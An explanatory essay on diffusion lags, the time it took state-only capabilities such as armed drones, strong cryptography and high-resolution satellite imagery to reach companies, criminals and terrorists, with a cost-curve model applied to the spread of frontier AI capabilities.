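# How Fast State-Only Capabilities Reached Non-State Groups, and What That Implies for Frontier AI

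## State-only capabilities and how the lag is measured

A U.S. Air Force crew fired the first missile launched in combat from a Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, over Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, according to the aviation writers Dudney and Boyne. Fifteen years later, in early October 2016, the Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden inside a drone. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point described this as a first for a terrorist group.

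Governments also once had a near monopoly on strong encryption, satellite photography and the best tools for breaking into foreign computers, all of which later reached companies, hobbyists or criminals. Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles have hardly spread beyond governments. A *state-only capability* is something that only governments can do at a given date, whether the barrier is secrecy, cost, law or skill. A *non-state group* is any actor outside government. This includes both mapping companies and terrorist cells, so it matters a good deal which kind of group acquires a capability.

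Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at any given time, has renewed interest in this history. A few developers build these models at great expense. People who study misuse want to know how long it will take for a dangerous skill that first appears in such a model, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid, to become available to anyone who wants it.

### Where the lag ends

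The *diffusion lag* is the time from a state's first working use of a capability (*first state use*) to a stated milestone among non-state groups. The choice of milestone can change the lag by decades. *Open availability* is the date from which anyone with money or an internet connection can obtain the capability. *First hostile use* is the first documented use by a criminal, insurgent or terrorist group. *Routine use* is the stage at which many such groups use it regularly.

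The milestones need not come in that order. In 1986 Afghan mujahedeen shot down three Soviet helicopters with four Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, which were never on open sale. The United States supplied the missiles as a *state sponsor*, a government that gives a non-state group equipment, training or information. RealClearHistory's *Terrorists Embrace Technology* (2020) contrasts weapons of this kind, products of a closed government system, with the handheld radios and cell phones that Somali fighters used in October 1993. The radios were openly available before they were put to hostile use.

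First hostile use is a convenient end point because newspapers tend to report it, but it is a poor guide to how much a technology matters. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, studied how violent groups adopted social media and drones, and described a four-stage curve. A group tries a consumer technology early and mostly does badly. The manufacturer keeps improving the product for ordinary customers, which also improves the group's results. The group's success rate then jumps, and afterwards companies and governments introduce countermeasures, with uncertain results. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues do not present this as a law, since sometimes a first attempt is very successful and the disappointments come later. Still, the first attempt and the breakthrough can be far apart in time, and countermeasures can reduce use even after it has become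 routine.

The gap was short for the Islamic State. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, found that its bombing campaign peaked in the spring of 2017, about half a year after the first killing, at 60 to more than 100 drone attacks a month. But this was only one group, and use is routine only when many groups have taken it up.

Economists who study ordinary technologies make much the same distinction. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo followed 31 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries. They separate the adoption lag, the delay before a technology arrives in a country, from the intensity with which people there use it. They also describe a usage lag, the number of years since the United States had the level of use that another country has now. In 1994, for example, Vietnam had as many personal computers per head as the United States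 had in 1980, a usage lag of 14 years. Adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies dating from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000, but developing economies still use technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones. These numbers do not carry over to insurgents, who, unlike countries, have to hide their purchases from an opposing air force. But for insurgents too, early arrival is probably weak evidence of heavy use.

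### Which level of performance

The fifteen years between the Predator's missile and the Islamic State's bomb are a lag only if the two are the same capability, and on most measures they are not. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-1B Predator* fact sheet, the aircraft has a range of 770 miles, carries a payload of 450 pounds and fires two laser-guided missiles, and a crew in the United States controls it by satellite. A system of four aircraft with its ground station cost $20 million in 2009 dollars. The modified shop-bought drones that appeared over Mosul carried a few pounds of explosive at most. Popular Science's *ISIS is dropping bombs with drones in Iraq* quotes an American colonel who called one of them "a very small quadcopter that drops a small munition". The drone that killed two soldiers in October 2016 was less capable still. The New Arab's *IS drone kills Kurdish fighters,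 hurts French troops* (2016) describes it as a hobby plane with explosives inside, which killed the soldiers while they were examining it.

A lag can only be measured for a specific level of performance. If the level is "a remotely piloted aircraft that kills someone", the lag is fifteen years or more, because the Predator far exceeded that level in 2001 and states could have reached it earlier. If the level is "a guided missile from an aircraft whose pilot sits on another continent", the events of October 2016 have no bearing on the lag. Both levels are reasonable to measure, but combining the start date of one with the end date of the other gives a misleading lag.

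A *fixed capability* is a set level of performance, such as sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. The *frontier* is the best performance available at any given time, and it rises over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how the two are connected in AI. In the model, hardware determines how many computing operations a sum of money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. Both improve, so each year it takes less money to reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and the same amount of money reaches a higher level (the "performance effect").

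Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors with different budgets and a "Capability X" that requires a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches it first, a company with a mid-sized budget second, and an individual last. By the time the individual does, the biggest spender has moved well beyond it. Capability X has spread, but the performance gap between the leader and the others may not have narrowed. Others can catch up, though, when a task has a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve.

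In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that a government worried about novices engineering smallpox is worried about a fixed capability, which gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Whether an *export control*, a legal rule requiring permission to send goods, software or knowledge abroad, can work depends on the target. In Toner's example, controls on advanced chips cannot stop someone from stacking eight of them in a basement, but they can plausibly limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand.

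She calls the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability the *adaptation buffer*. It is close to a diffusion lag that ends at open availability, except that the first demonstration usually comes from a company rather than a state.

### What a falling price predicts

A *cost curve* shows how the price of a fixed capability falls over time. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold each year on average.

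Suppose that a capability costs C at first, that a group can spend B, and that the price falls k-fold a year. After t years the price is C divided by k multiplied by itself t times, or C/k^t. The group can pay once that figure has dropped to B, and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an invented example, with a capability that costs $100 million when it first appears and a group that has $100,000. The price has to fall a thousandfold. At threefold a year that takes 6.91/1.10, or about 6.3 years, and at sixfold a year about 3.9.

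| Yearly fall in price | Years until $100,000 is enough | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Because of the logarithm, a small budget delays a group less than one might expect. If the price falls threefold a year, a group with a tenth of another's budget waits only about two years longer. The rate k affects the wait more, and if the price does not fall at all, a group that cannot afford the capability now never will unless its budget grows. A budget that doubles every year has the same effect as doubling k.

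The threefold and sixfold rates come from published estimates. Three of the estimates of AI efficiency gains collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) fall between 2.5- and 3.2-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues of about sixfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold. These figures measure efficiency in computing operations, not dollars. Hardware also gets cheaper, by about 1.5-fold a year according to *From AGI to ASI*, so a threefold gain in efficiency means roughly a 4.5-fold fall in cost, and the wait in the example drops from 6.3 years to 4.6.

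The uncertainty is wider than the gap between three and six. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Gundlach and colleagues, gives one estimate of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. In the invented example, that interval means a wait of 3.6 to 16 years. The prices customers pay to use a model of fixed ability have fallen even faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the test, partly because developers spend more on training to make models cheap to run. For a group that only needs to rent a model, not train one, costs fall at something closer to this rate.

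The formula gives the date when a group could afford a capability, but it leaves out secrecy, skill and motive, which are often bigger obstacles than price. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023, so the price may fall mainly for insiders. The skill that matters most is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice or from one another and which written instructions do not convey. For example, an experienced laboratory worker can see that a cell culture is going wrong before the checks in any protocol would reveal it. On motive, *More Bang for the Buck?*, a study from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, argues that terrorists need the "software" of a new technology as well as the "hardware" before they can use it for mass destruction, and that a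 group's culture and internal inertia can hold it back even then.

Those factors all lengthen the wait, but the formula also omits some that shorten it. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has released, does not pay to train it. The mujahedeen were given Stingers, so they did not have to wait for the price to fall. The actual wait can therefore be longer or shorter than the formula predicts. The formula is most useful where price is the main obstacle, and the case histories examine whether that was often true of past capabilities.

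### Missing dates and unfinished lags

States tend to hide when they first acquired a capability, which is the date from which the lag should be measured. Public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, is the clearest example. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered it in the early 1970s, and outside researchers later found it independently. According to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, GCHQ did not reveal that it had discovered the method first until 1997. A historian writing in 1996 would have concluded that there was no lag, because civilians appeared to have been first. Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite programme, began operating in August 1960, but the government did not declassify it until February 1995, according to the NRO's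 *The CORONA Program*.

The date a state first had a hacking technique may never become public. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) wrote in *Why It's Important to Publish the NSA Programs* that "today's NSA secret techniques are tomorrow's PhD theses" and, soon after, criminals' tools. This sequence is plausible, but outsiders can rarely tell what year it began.

A start date that is too late makes a lag look too short. The end date can also be too late, which makes the lag look too long, because criminals and insurgents keep secrets too and their first documented use may not be their first use. For example, Popular Science called it likely that some other group had worked out how to drop grenades from small drones before the Islamic State did. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

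Some lags have not ended. The Soviet Union first successfully flew an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, and non-state groups still have no access to such missiles, as the Combating Terrorism Center notes in an analysis of weapons smuggling. As of late 2026, we know only that this lag exceeds 69 years. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and it is hard to average. If three capabilities have lags of 10 years, 15 years and "more than 69", dropping the third gives a badly misleading mean of 12.5 years. Entering it as 69 gives about 31, which is still too low. The median is 15 however long the third lag turns out to be, so it is the safer summary as long as fewer than half of the lags are unfinished. But the median does not correct for the bias in a list that someone drew up by looking for capabilities that had already spread.

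## Case history: strong cryptography

Strong cryptography has spread about as completely as a state-only capability can. Until the 1970s, it was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). A small commercial market existed, but the government classified the most advanced techniques and kept them mainly for soldiers, diplomats and spies. Today anyone with a phone uses encryption that would have been a state secret then.

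The ability to make a strong cipher spreads faster than the ability to break one, because a cipher is a procedure that a programmer can write down and copy for free. Breaking one can require special hardware, a supply of intercepted messages, and mathematics that the people who know it prefer not to publish.

### Keys and key length

Encryption scrambles a message using an algorithm and a *key*. The algorithm may be public, but in conventional systems the sender and receiver share the key and keep it secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, keys in 2001 were usually 40 to 128 bits (ones or zeros) long. If the algorithm has no weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

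In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to crack a 40-bit key, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) recounts an older estimate for a much richer attacker. The Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine with a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, would cost about $20 million. The times below follow from those two figures.

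| Key length | Number of keys | Personal computer of 1992 | $20 million machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about a month | about a second |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | about 5,500 years | about 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | about 10^19 years |

A government can find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility, but a hobbyist cannot. Neither can find a 128-bit key this way, and the hobbyist can encrypt with one on a home computer. A modest increase in key length therefore removes most of the advantage that money gives an attacker, while requiring almost no extra computation from the defender.

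Public-key cryptography gives each person a public key and a matching private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, so people can exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key.

### The double discovery

In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the vast quantities of keys they needed, as the GCHQ cryptographer James Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Everyone assumed that secure communication required a shared secret. Ellis stopped believing this after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The speaker needs no key, because the receiver takes part in the scrambling. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and one night he proved in a few minutes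 that it could. His proof, in a classified paper of January 1970, relied on impossibly large look-up tables, so it showed that a method could exist but did not supply one.

*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), dated 20 November 1973 and barely a page long, describes the first workable method. The receiver picks two prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message, a number smaller than N, to the power N, divides the result by N and transmits the remainder. Anyone who knows P and Q can reverse this quickly.

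As an example with small primes, let P be 5 and Q be 7, so that N is 35, and let the message be 3. Three to the 35th power leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 35, so the sender transmits 12. The receiver, who knows the primes, can work out that the powers for decoding are 5 and 3. Twelve to the fifth power leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and twelve cubed leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both is 3, so that is the message. An eavesdropper who sees only 35 and 12 must first factor 35, which is easy here but very hard when the primes are enormous.

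The NSA's biography page wrongly attributes this 1973 system to Ellis and says that Clifford Cocks designed protocols for using it. The note carries Cocks's name, and in it he presents the system as a possible implementation of Ellis's proposal. Ellis wrote that his own number theory was weak, that he left practical versions to others, and that the first workable idea came from Cocks. In January 1974, a third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, cited Cocks's note in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, which set out a different scheme. Ellis also complained that people often credited him with a later method of Williamson's because he had described it at internal meetings, so the NSA page may repeat an old confusion.

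Diffie and Hellman knew none of this when they presented the general idea at a conference in New York in June 1976. In November they published a practical way for two people to agree on a key over an open line, essentially the same as Williamson's later method. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, followed in April 1977 with RSA, named after their initials. Cocks's scheme is a special case of it. In an October 1976 damage assessment, an NSA official concluded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer". Bomgardner quotes the assessment in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history article. GCHQ began to release its own papers on 16 December 1997, according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*.

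The general idea therefore took six years and five months to appear publicly, and the factoring method took three years and four months. The lag for key agreement is harder to determine. Williamson wrote the method down in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published, but Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier. If we count from Williamson's related paper of January 1974, the lag is two years and ten months.

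These lags are the time between discoveries, not the time since a state first used the method, and GCHQ does not seem to have used it early. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that it was by then being considered for possible applications. In the speech *Front doors and strong locks*, Robert Hannigan (2016), then GCHQ's director, blamed the slow early development on the relatively high cost of processing. There may therefore have been little or no lag between state and non-state use. Although the British solution was secret, the problem it solved was obvious to anyone who wanted strangers to communicate securely over a computer network.

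### An attack that stayed secret

Secrecy worked better for a method of breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. In 1977 the U.S. government adopted IBM's cipher, with its key cut from 128 bits to 56, as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for sensitive but unclassified data. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a trapdoor. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of the IBM team, attributes the silence to a powerful attack that the designers knew about and had built DES to resist. Explaining the design would have revealed the attack.

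The attack, *differential cryptanalysis*, starts from two messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. DES mixes in the key using exclusive-or, which flips a message bit wherever the key bit is one. The same key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them is unchanged and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. The difference then passes through eight small look-up tables, which turn some input differences into certain output differences more often than chance would. For one input difference to the first table, eight of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference. If all 16 conceivable output differences were equally common, each would come from two pairs. DES repeats this process for 16 rounds. An attacker who collects enough message pairs can find some whose differences followed a predicted path all the way through, and use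 them to work out bits of the key.

IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Coppersmith writes that, after discussions with the NSA, it was decided that publication would weaken the American advantage over other countries. Some of the ideas appeared in the open literature in 1988. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before a series of papers by Eli Biham and Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988. The lag from 1974 to Murphy's publication is about 16 years. Biham and Shamir give a figure of 18 years, which covers the whole period in which the IBM team kept silent, up to about 1992. The 16-year figure probably understates the state's lead, because the NSA may have known of the method before IBM did.

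| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Public-key system based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key agreement over an open line | between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | about 16 years or more |

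Four discoveries are too few to establish a rule about attack and defence, but the difference makes sense. Outsiders had a commercial reason to look for a way to share keys, while few had both the motive and the training to study how a government-approved cipher might fail.

Even after 1990, knowing the attack did not make it practical to read DES messages. Biham and Shamir needed the target's machine to encrypt 2^47 messages of their choosing, more than a million billion bytes, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. The method was much more effective against weaker designs. Biham and Shamir could break a version of DES cut to eight rounds in two minutes on a personal computer. Breaking RSA was also slow. Its inventors published a 129-digit challenge number in 1977, and nobody found its two factors until 1994, according to the Internet Hall of Fame.

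### From a published method to a program anyone could run

Companies could use DES almost at once. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 voice, data and file encryption products based on it, according to the National Research Council. DES was openly available only in a limited sense, because the buyers were largely businesses, including banks, and the key was short enough that a wealthy government could try every possibility.

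Public-key encryption took longer because it needed far more computing. Rivest put the time for one RSA decryption at around 30 seconds on a VAX, a million-instruction-per-second computer that a university department might own. A microcomputer of the early 1980s took about two minutes to process a 200-digit number, or around five bits of message a second. If processor speeds doubled every two years, the VAX's 30 seconds would fall to one second in about a decade. At that rate, home machines would reach a tolerable speed in roughly 1990.

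Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Friends uploaded it to the internet on 6 June 1991, as Zimmermann (2021) recalls in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, a good code-breaker could have defeated the first version. The second, released in September 1992, had much better cryptography and came in ten languages. The first version of PGP appeared 14 years after RSA was published and 17 and a half years after Cocks's note.

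Slow computers probably explain most of that wait, but patents mattered too. Zimmermann used the patented algorithms without permission, and the patent holders objected. Developers could not freely include RSA in their products until the American patent expired in September 2000, as Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History* notes.

Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993, because American law treated encryption software as a munition and PGP had spread abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated, and the government dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. While the investigation was open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not contest the publisher's implicit claim that the First Amendment protected the book. Volunteers later scanned the printed source code of a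 newer version and put the program on a server in Norway.

The source code may have mattered more than the program. Robert Morris Sr., a retired NSA official, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried that the code would show many people how to write strong public-key software. If so, the agency had been protected partly by how few programmers could turn published mathematics into a secure program, and a working example that anyone could read weakened that protection.

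### What export controls delayed

The American government first tried to control the research itself. In the late 1970s an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk on public-key work by the Stanford group could break export law, but the talk went ahead. The agency put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, but the government later lifted the order. The NSA also hoped that a study group of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication. The group proposed only that authors voluntarily submit papers for review, and the NSA has asked for few changes to those papers since the scheme began in 1980.

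Diffie and Landau argue that the government, unable to control what people knew about cryptography, then succeeded in influencing what companies put into their products. Encryption products were classed as munitions, so exporting them required an individual licence that named the final customer and could take months to get. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have built a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but two versions cost more, had to work with each other, and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Buyers could not easily add security afterwards, because it works properly only when engineers design it in from the start. So many companies sold the weak version everywhere, and export controls reduced the use of encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it.

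The rules changed in steps during the 1990s. A 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security gave quick approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. Such keys protected personnel records poorly, but the NSA had reason to dislike even this much encryption. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording, and it cannot do so if too many are encrypted, even weakly.

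In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys. AT&T had announced an encrypted phone the year before, and the government wanted to keep phones that defeated wiretaps from reaching a mass market. Clipper became a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, but it had few buyers.

In late 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the State Department's munitions list and moved its export controls to the Commerce Department, but many of the old conditions remained. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for authorities to recover the keys within two years. The administration dropped that condition in 1998, but by then customers expected 128-bit keys. New rules on 14 January 2000 allowed companies to export retail products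 with keys of any length to almost every country after a technical review.

The controls probably deserve less credit than Diffie and Landau give them in judging that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For much of that time the market outside government was tiny, and public-key encryption was too slow for ordinary machines until about 1990, so the rules had little to hold back. They could plausibly have made a large difference only in the last decade. Diffie and Landau concede that even then, companies would have paid for a separate domestic version if American customers had wanted security badly enough. Encryption also costs a lot to set up and brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it, which would have slowed its adoption under any law.

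Diffie also had an interest, as a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company. But a National Research Council panel with less at stake reached the same central conclusion in 1996, that export rules held back encryption at home. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and many were former officials whom opponents of the controls had expected to side with the government. The rules seem to have delayed stronger encryption in ordinary commercial products by several years, up to about ten, but PGP shows that they did very little to stop a determined individual.

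### Criminals and terrorists

The best early evidence on hostile use comes from Denning and Baugh's September 1997 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Starting in February 1997, they emailed a questionnaire about cases involving encryption to two professional mailing lists and many individual investigators. They also sought information from the FBI and talked informally to police contacts, including some outside the United States. They did not attempt a complete survey of police forces and had no access to classified cases, so the results are weakest on terrorists and foreign targets of the NSA.

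The FBI's computer forensics team estimated that it had encountered encryption in 5 to 6% of about 2,000 cases in 1996, or more than 100. Denning and Baugh applied the 5% figure to their estimate of all computer forensics cases and got 250 to 500 cases involving encryption in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide. The worldwide figure implies a total of 10,000 to 20,000 computer forensics cases, for which they had no direct count. They estimated that the number of cases involving encryption was growing by 50 to 100% a year. At those rates, 500 to 1,000 cases would become about 3,800 to 32,000 after five years, so the survey is better evidence that use was rising than of how fast it was rising.

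Most of the investigations they heard about succeeded despite the encryption. Suspects handed over the key, police found it on a disk or guessed the password, or other evidence was enough. AccessData, a company that recovered lost or locked files, reported success with 80 to 85% of large-scale commercial software. In 90% of the systems it broke, the weakness lay somewhere other than the encryption. Some ability to break encryption had thus reached private companies, but it depended on poorly designed products and careless users. Some cases still took months or years longer, and a few cost agencies hundreds of thousands of dollars. The FBI's director reported that encryption had defeated 5 wiretaps in 1995 and 12 in 1996.

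Two terrorist cases fit this pattern. Investigators decrypted files belonging to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and to Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. Prosecutors could have convicted Yousef on unencrypted evidence alone. Police seized his laptop in Manila in January 1995, so at least one terrorist was using computer encryption by then, about 18 years after DES was published and less than four years after PGP was released.

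Organised crime groups had more money than hackers or lone offenders but used encryption less. Most investigators had not yet seen substantial use by large groups, which found it troublesome and already felt fairly safe from the police. Among the exceptions, the Cali cartel in Colombia was encrypting phone calls, Dutch groups had hired hackers to set up encryption for them, and the Italian mafia had reportedly downloaded PGP. Paedophiles and computer hackers, who tended to have the technical skill, mostly installed PGP themselves. Strong encryption was free by 1997, so these differences must have come from skill and motive.

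The attacks of 11 September 2001 did not change cryptography policy much. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. A senator's call for new controls got no support from the administration and soon lapsed. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, Diffie and Landau also write that the NSA had accepted the relaxed rules of 2000 knowing that some traffic would become unreadable.

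Jihadist groups later produced their own tools. In January 2007 the Global Islamic Media Front, a propaganda network that supported al-Qaeda, released Mujahideen Secrets, a program that combined public-key and conventional encryption. PGP had been released nearly 16 years earlier, was free, and had received far more outside scrutiny. Using a specifically jihadist program also marked people as worth watching.

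Phone makers and messaging companies soon made such programs unnecessary. Apple introduced iMessage in 2011 with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys. In September 2014 it changed its phone software so that it could no longer unlock most of the data on a customer's phone for the police. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption by default for all of its roughly one billion users. A month earlier, Hannigan had described a shift among terrorists from purpose-built systems to the services everyone uses.

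Denning and Baugh had predicted in 1997 that many criminals would simply use whatever encryption came with popular products. Routine use by terrorist groups is hard to date precisely, but the mid-2010s is a reasonable estimate. That is about forty years after Cocks's note and twenty after the seizure of Yousef's laptop. For most of those last twenty years, the main obstacle was that encryption was inconvenient to use.

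## Case history: satellite imagery

Copying a cipher costs nothing, but taking a photograph from orbit requires a large telescope, a rocket to launch it and a way to get the pictures back to Earth. For more than a decade after the American Corona satellite program first succeeded in 1960, only the United States and the Soviet Union took such photographs. Insurgents later got satellite images without having their own satellites, because they needed only a company that would sell them the pictures or a website that gave them away.

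### What a satellite can see

*Ground resolution* is the size of the smallest object a viewer can distinguish in an image. Companies usually quote the width of ground that one pixel covers, which is smaller, because it takes several pixels to recognise an object. The table below uses a football pitch of 105 by 68 metres and a car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres.

| Pixel width | Pixels on the pitch | Pixels on the car | What a viewer can make out |
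|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 1 | about 0.001 | coastlines, forests, the outline of a city |
| 10 m | 71 | about 0.1 | runways, main roads, large buildings |
| 1 m | 7,140 | 8 | houses, vehicles, parked aircraft |
| 30 cm | 79,000 | 90 | a saloon car as opposed to a pickup, damage to one roof |

Physics limits how sharp an image can be. A telescope blurs together details smaller than about

1.22 × h × λ / D

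where h is the satellite's height, λ the wavelength of the light and D the width of the mirror. For a one-metre mirror 250 km up, the limit in visible light is about 17 cm. A wider mirror is expensive to build and launch, and a satellite in a lower orbit meets more air, which drags it down sooner. The American company Albedo designed its first satellite, Clarity-1, for pixels of 10 cm. Its founder, posting online as topherhaddad, agreed that pixel width is not the true definition of resolution, though the industry uses the two terms interchangeably.

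*Revisit time* is the time between one picture of a place and the next. Landsat 1, the first American civilian land-imaging satellite, passed over the same place every 18 days. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), the American company Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. A customer can locate a building with a two-year-old picture but needs one from today to locate a missile launcher, because the launcher can move.

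### The lag for one-metre images

The government figures in this table are less certain than the others because resolution is among the last details intelligence agencies release. The figures for the KH-11, an American spy satellite that first flew in December 1976, are estimates from outside the government.

| Date | Best known US government resolution | Best on public sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 12 m (Corona) | none |
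| 1963–66 | 1.2 m, improving to 0.6 m (Gambit) | none |
| 1972 | 0.6 m or better (Gambit, Hexagon) | 80 m (Landsat 1) |
| 1986 | 0.10 to 0.15 m (KH-11) | 10 m (SPOT 1, France) |
| 1992 | as in 1986 | 2 m (Russian film) |
| 1999 | as in 1986 | 1 m (Ikonos) |
| 2001 | as in 1986 | 0.6 m (QuickBird) |
| 2007–08 | as in 1986 | 0.5 m (WorldView-1, GeoEye-1) |
| 2014–15 | as in 1986 | 0.3 m (WorldView-3) |
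| 2026 | about 0.1 m or better | 0.3 m by camera, about 0.25 m by radar |

The last government figure is based on a photograph of an Iranian launch site that President Trump posted on Twitter in August 2019. Outside analysts estimated the photograph's resolution at 10 cm or better.

American spy satellites reached one-metre resolution between 1963 and 1966. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to match them, reached orbit on 24 September 1999, so the diffusion lag to open availability is 33 to 36 years for one-metre images. The lag is about 25 years for 10 m images and at least 38 years for 30 cm images, or longer if the last Gambit satellites achieved 30 cm resolution before the KH-11 flew.

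The lags did not get shorter, but the best imagery on sale came closer to the government's in resolution. In 1972 the government could see detail more than a hundred times finer than anything on sale, and by 2015 about three times finer. Mirror size and atmospheric blurring limit how much detail a satellite can capture, so the government hit a performance ceiling while others were still improving. In AI, a similar ceiling let latecomers catch up at recognizing handwritten digits.

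Companies could plausibly have sold one-metre pictures much earlier than they did, but they lacked permission, and before the Cold War ended they may also have lacked enough customers to pay for a satellite. Missing know-how cannot explain a lag of more than three decades. Lockheed was a main contractor for Corona and later built Ikonos. Eastman Kodak made the cameras for Gambit and, a third of a century later, Ikonos.

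### Licences and shutter control

A 1978 directive limited American civilian satellites to a resolution of 10 m. The Reagan administration dropped that limit in 1988, two years after France's SPOT 1 had matched it, a clear case of a rule changing to follow foreign competition.

The licensing laws are harder to classify. The Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984 let private companies apply to operate imaging satellites, but Congress mainly wanted to transfer Landsat to private business, and no company flew a satellite under the act. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 replaced it with easier terms. Private systems were still not in orbit that year, according to *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule under which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration now issues the licences.

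In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive that favoured licences for anything that foreign sellers already offered or planned to offer. The next month Lockheed received a licence for a one-metre satellite. The sharpest images then on sale were Russian, at 2 m, so the United States was moving ahead of its competitors, although it expected them to catch up. In return the government kept *shutter control*, the power to order a company to stop taking or releasing images of an area. In 2014 it again moved first, allowing sales at 25 cm when the best European images were at about 50 cm. For six years before that, GeoEye-1 had taken images at 41 cm, and its operator had blurred them to 50 cm for ordinary customers solely because the law required it.

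The government has never formally used shutter control, as Columbia Journalism Review notes. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on a commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution, which worked because no other commercial satellite could do so.

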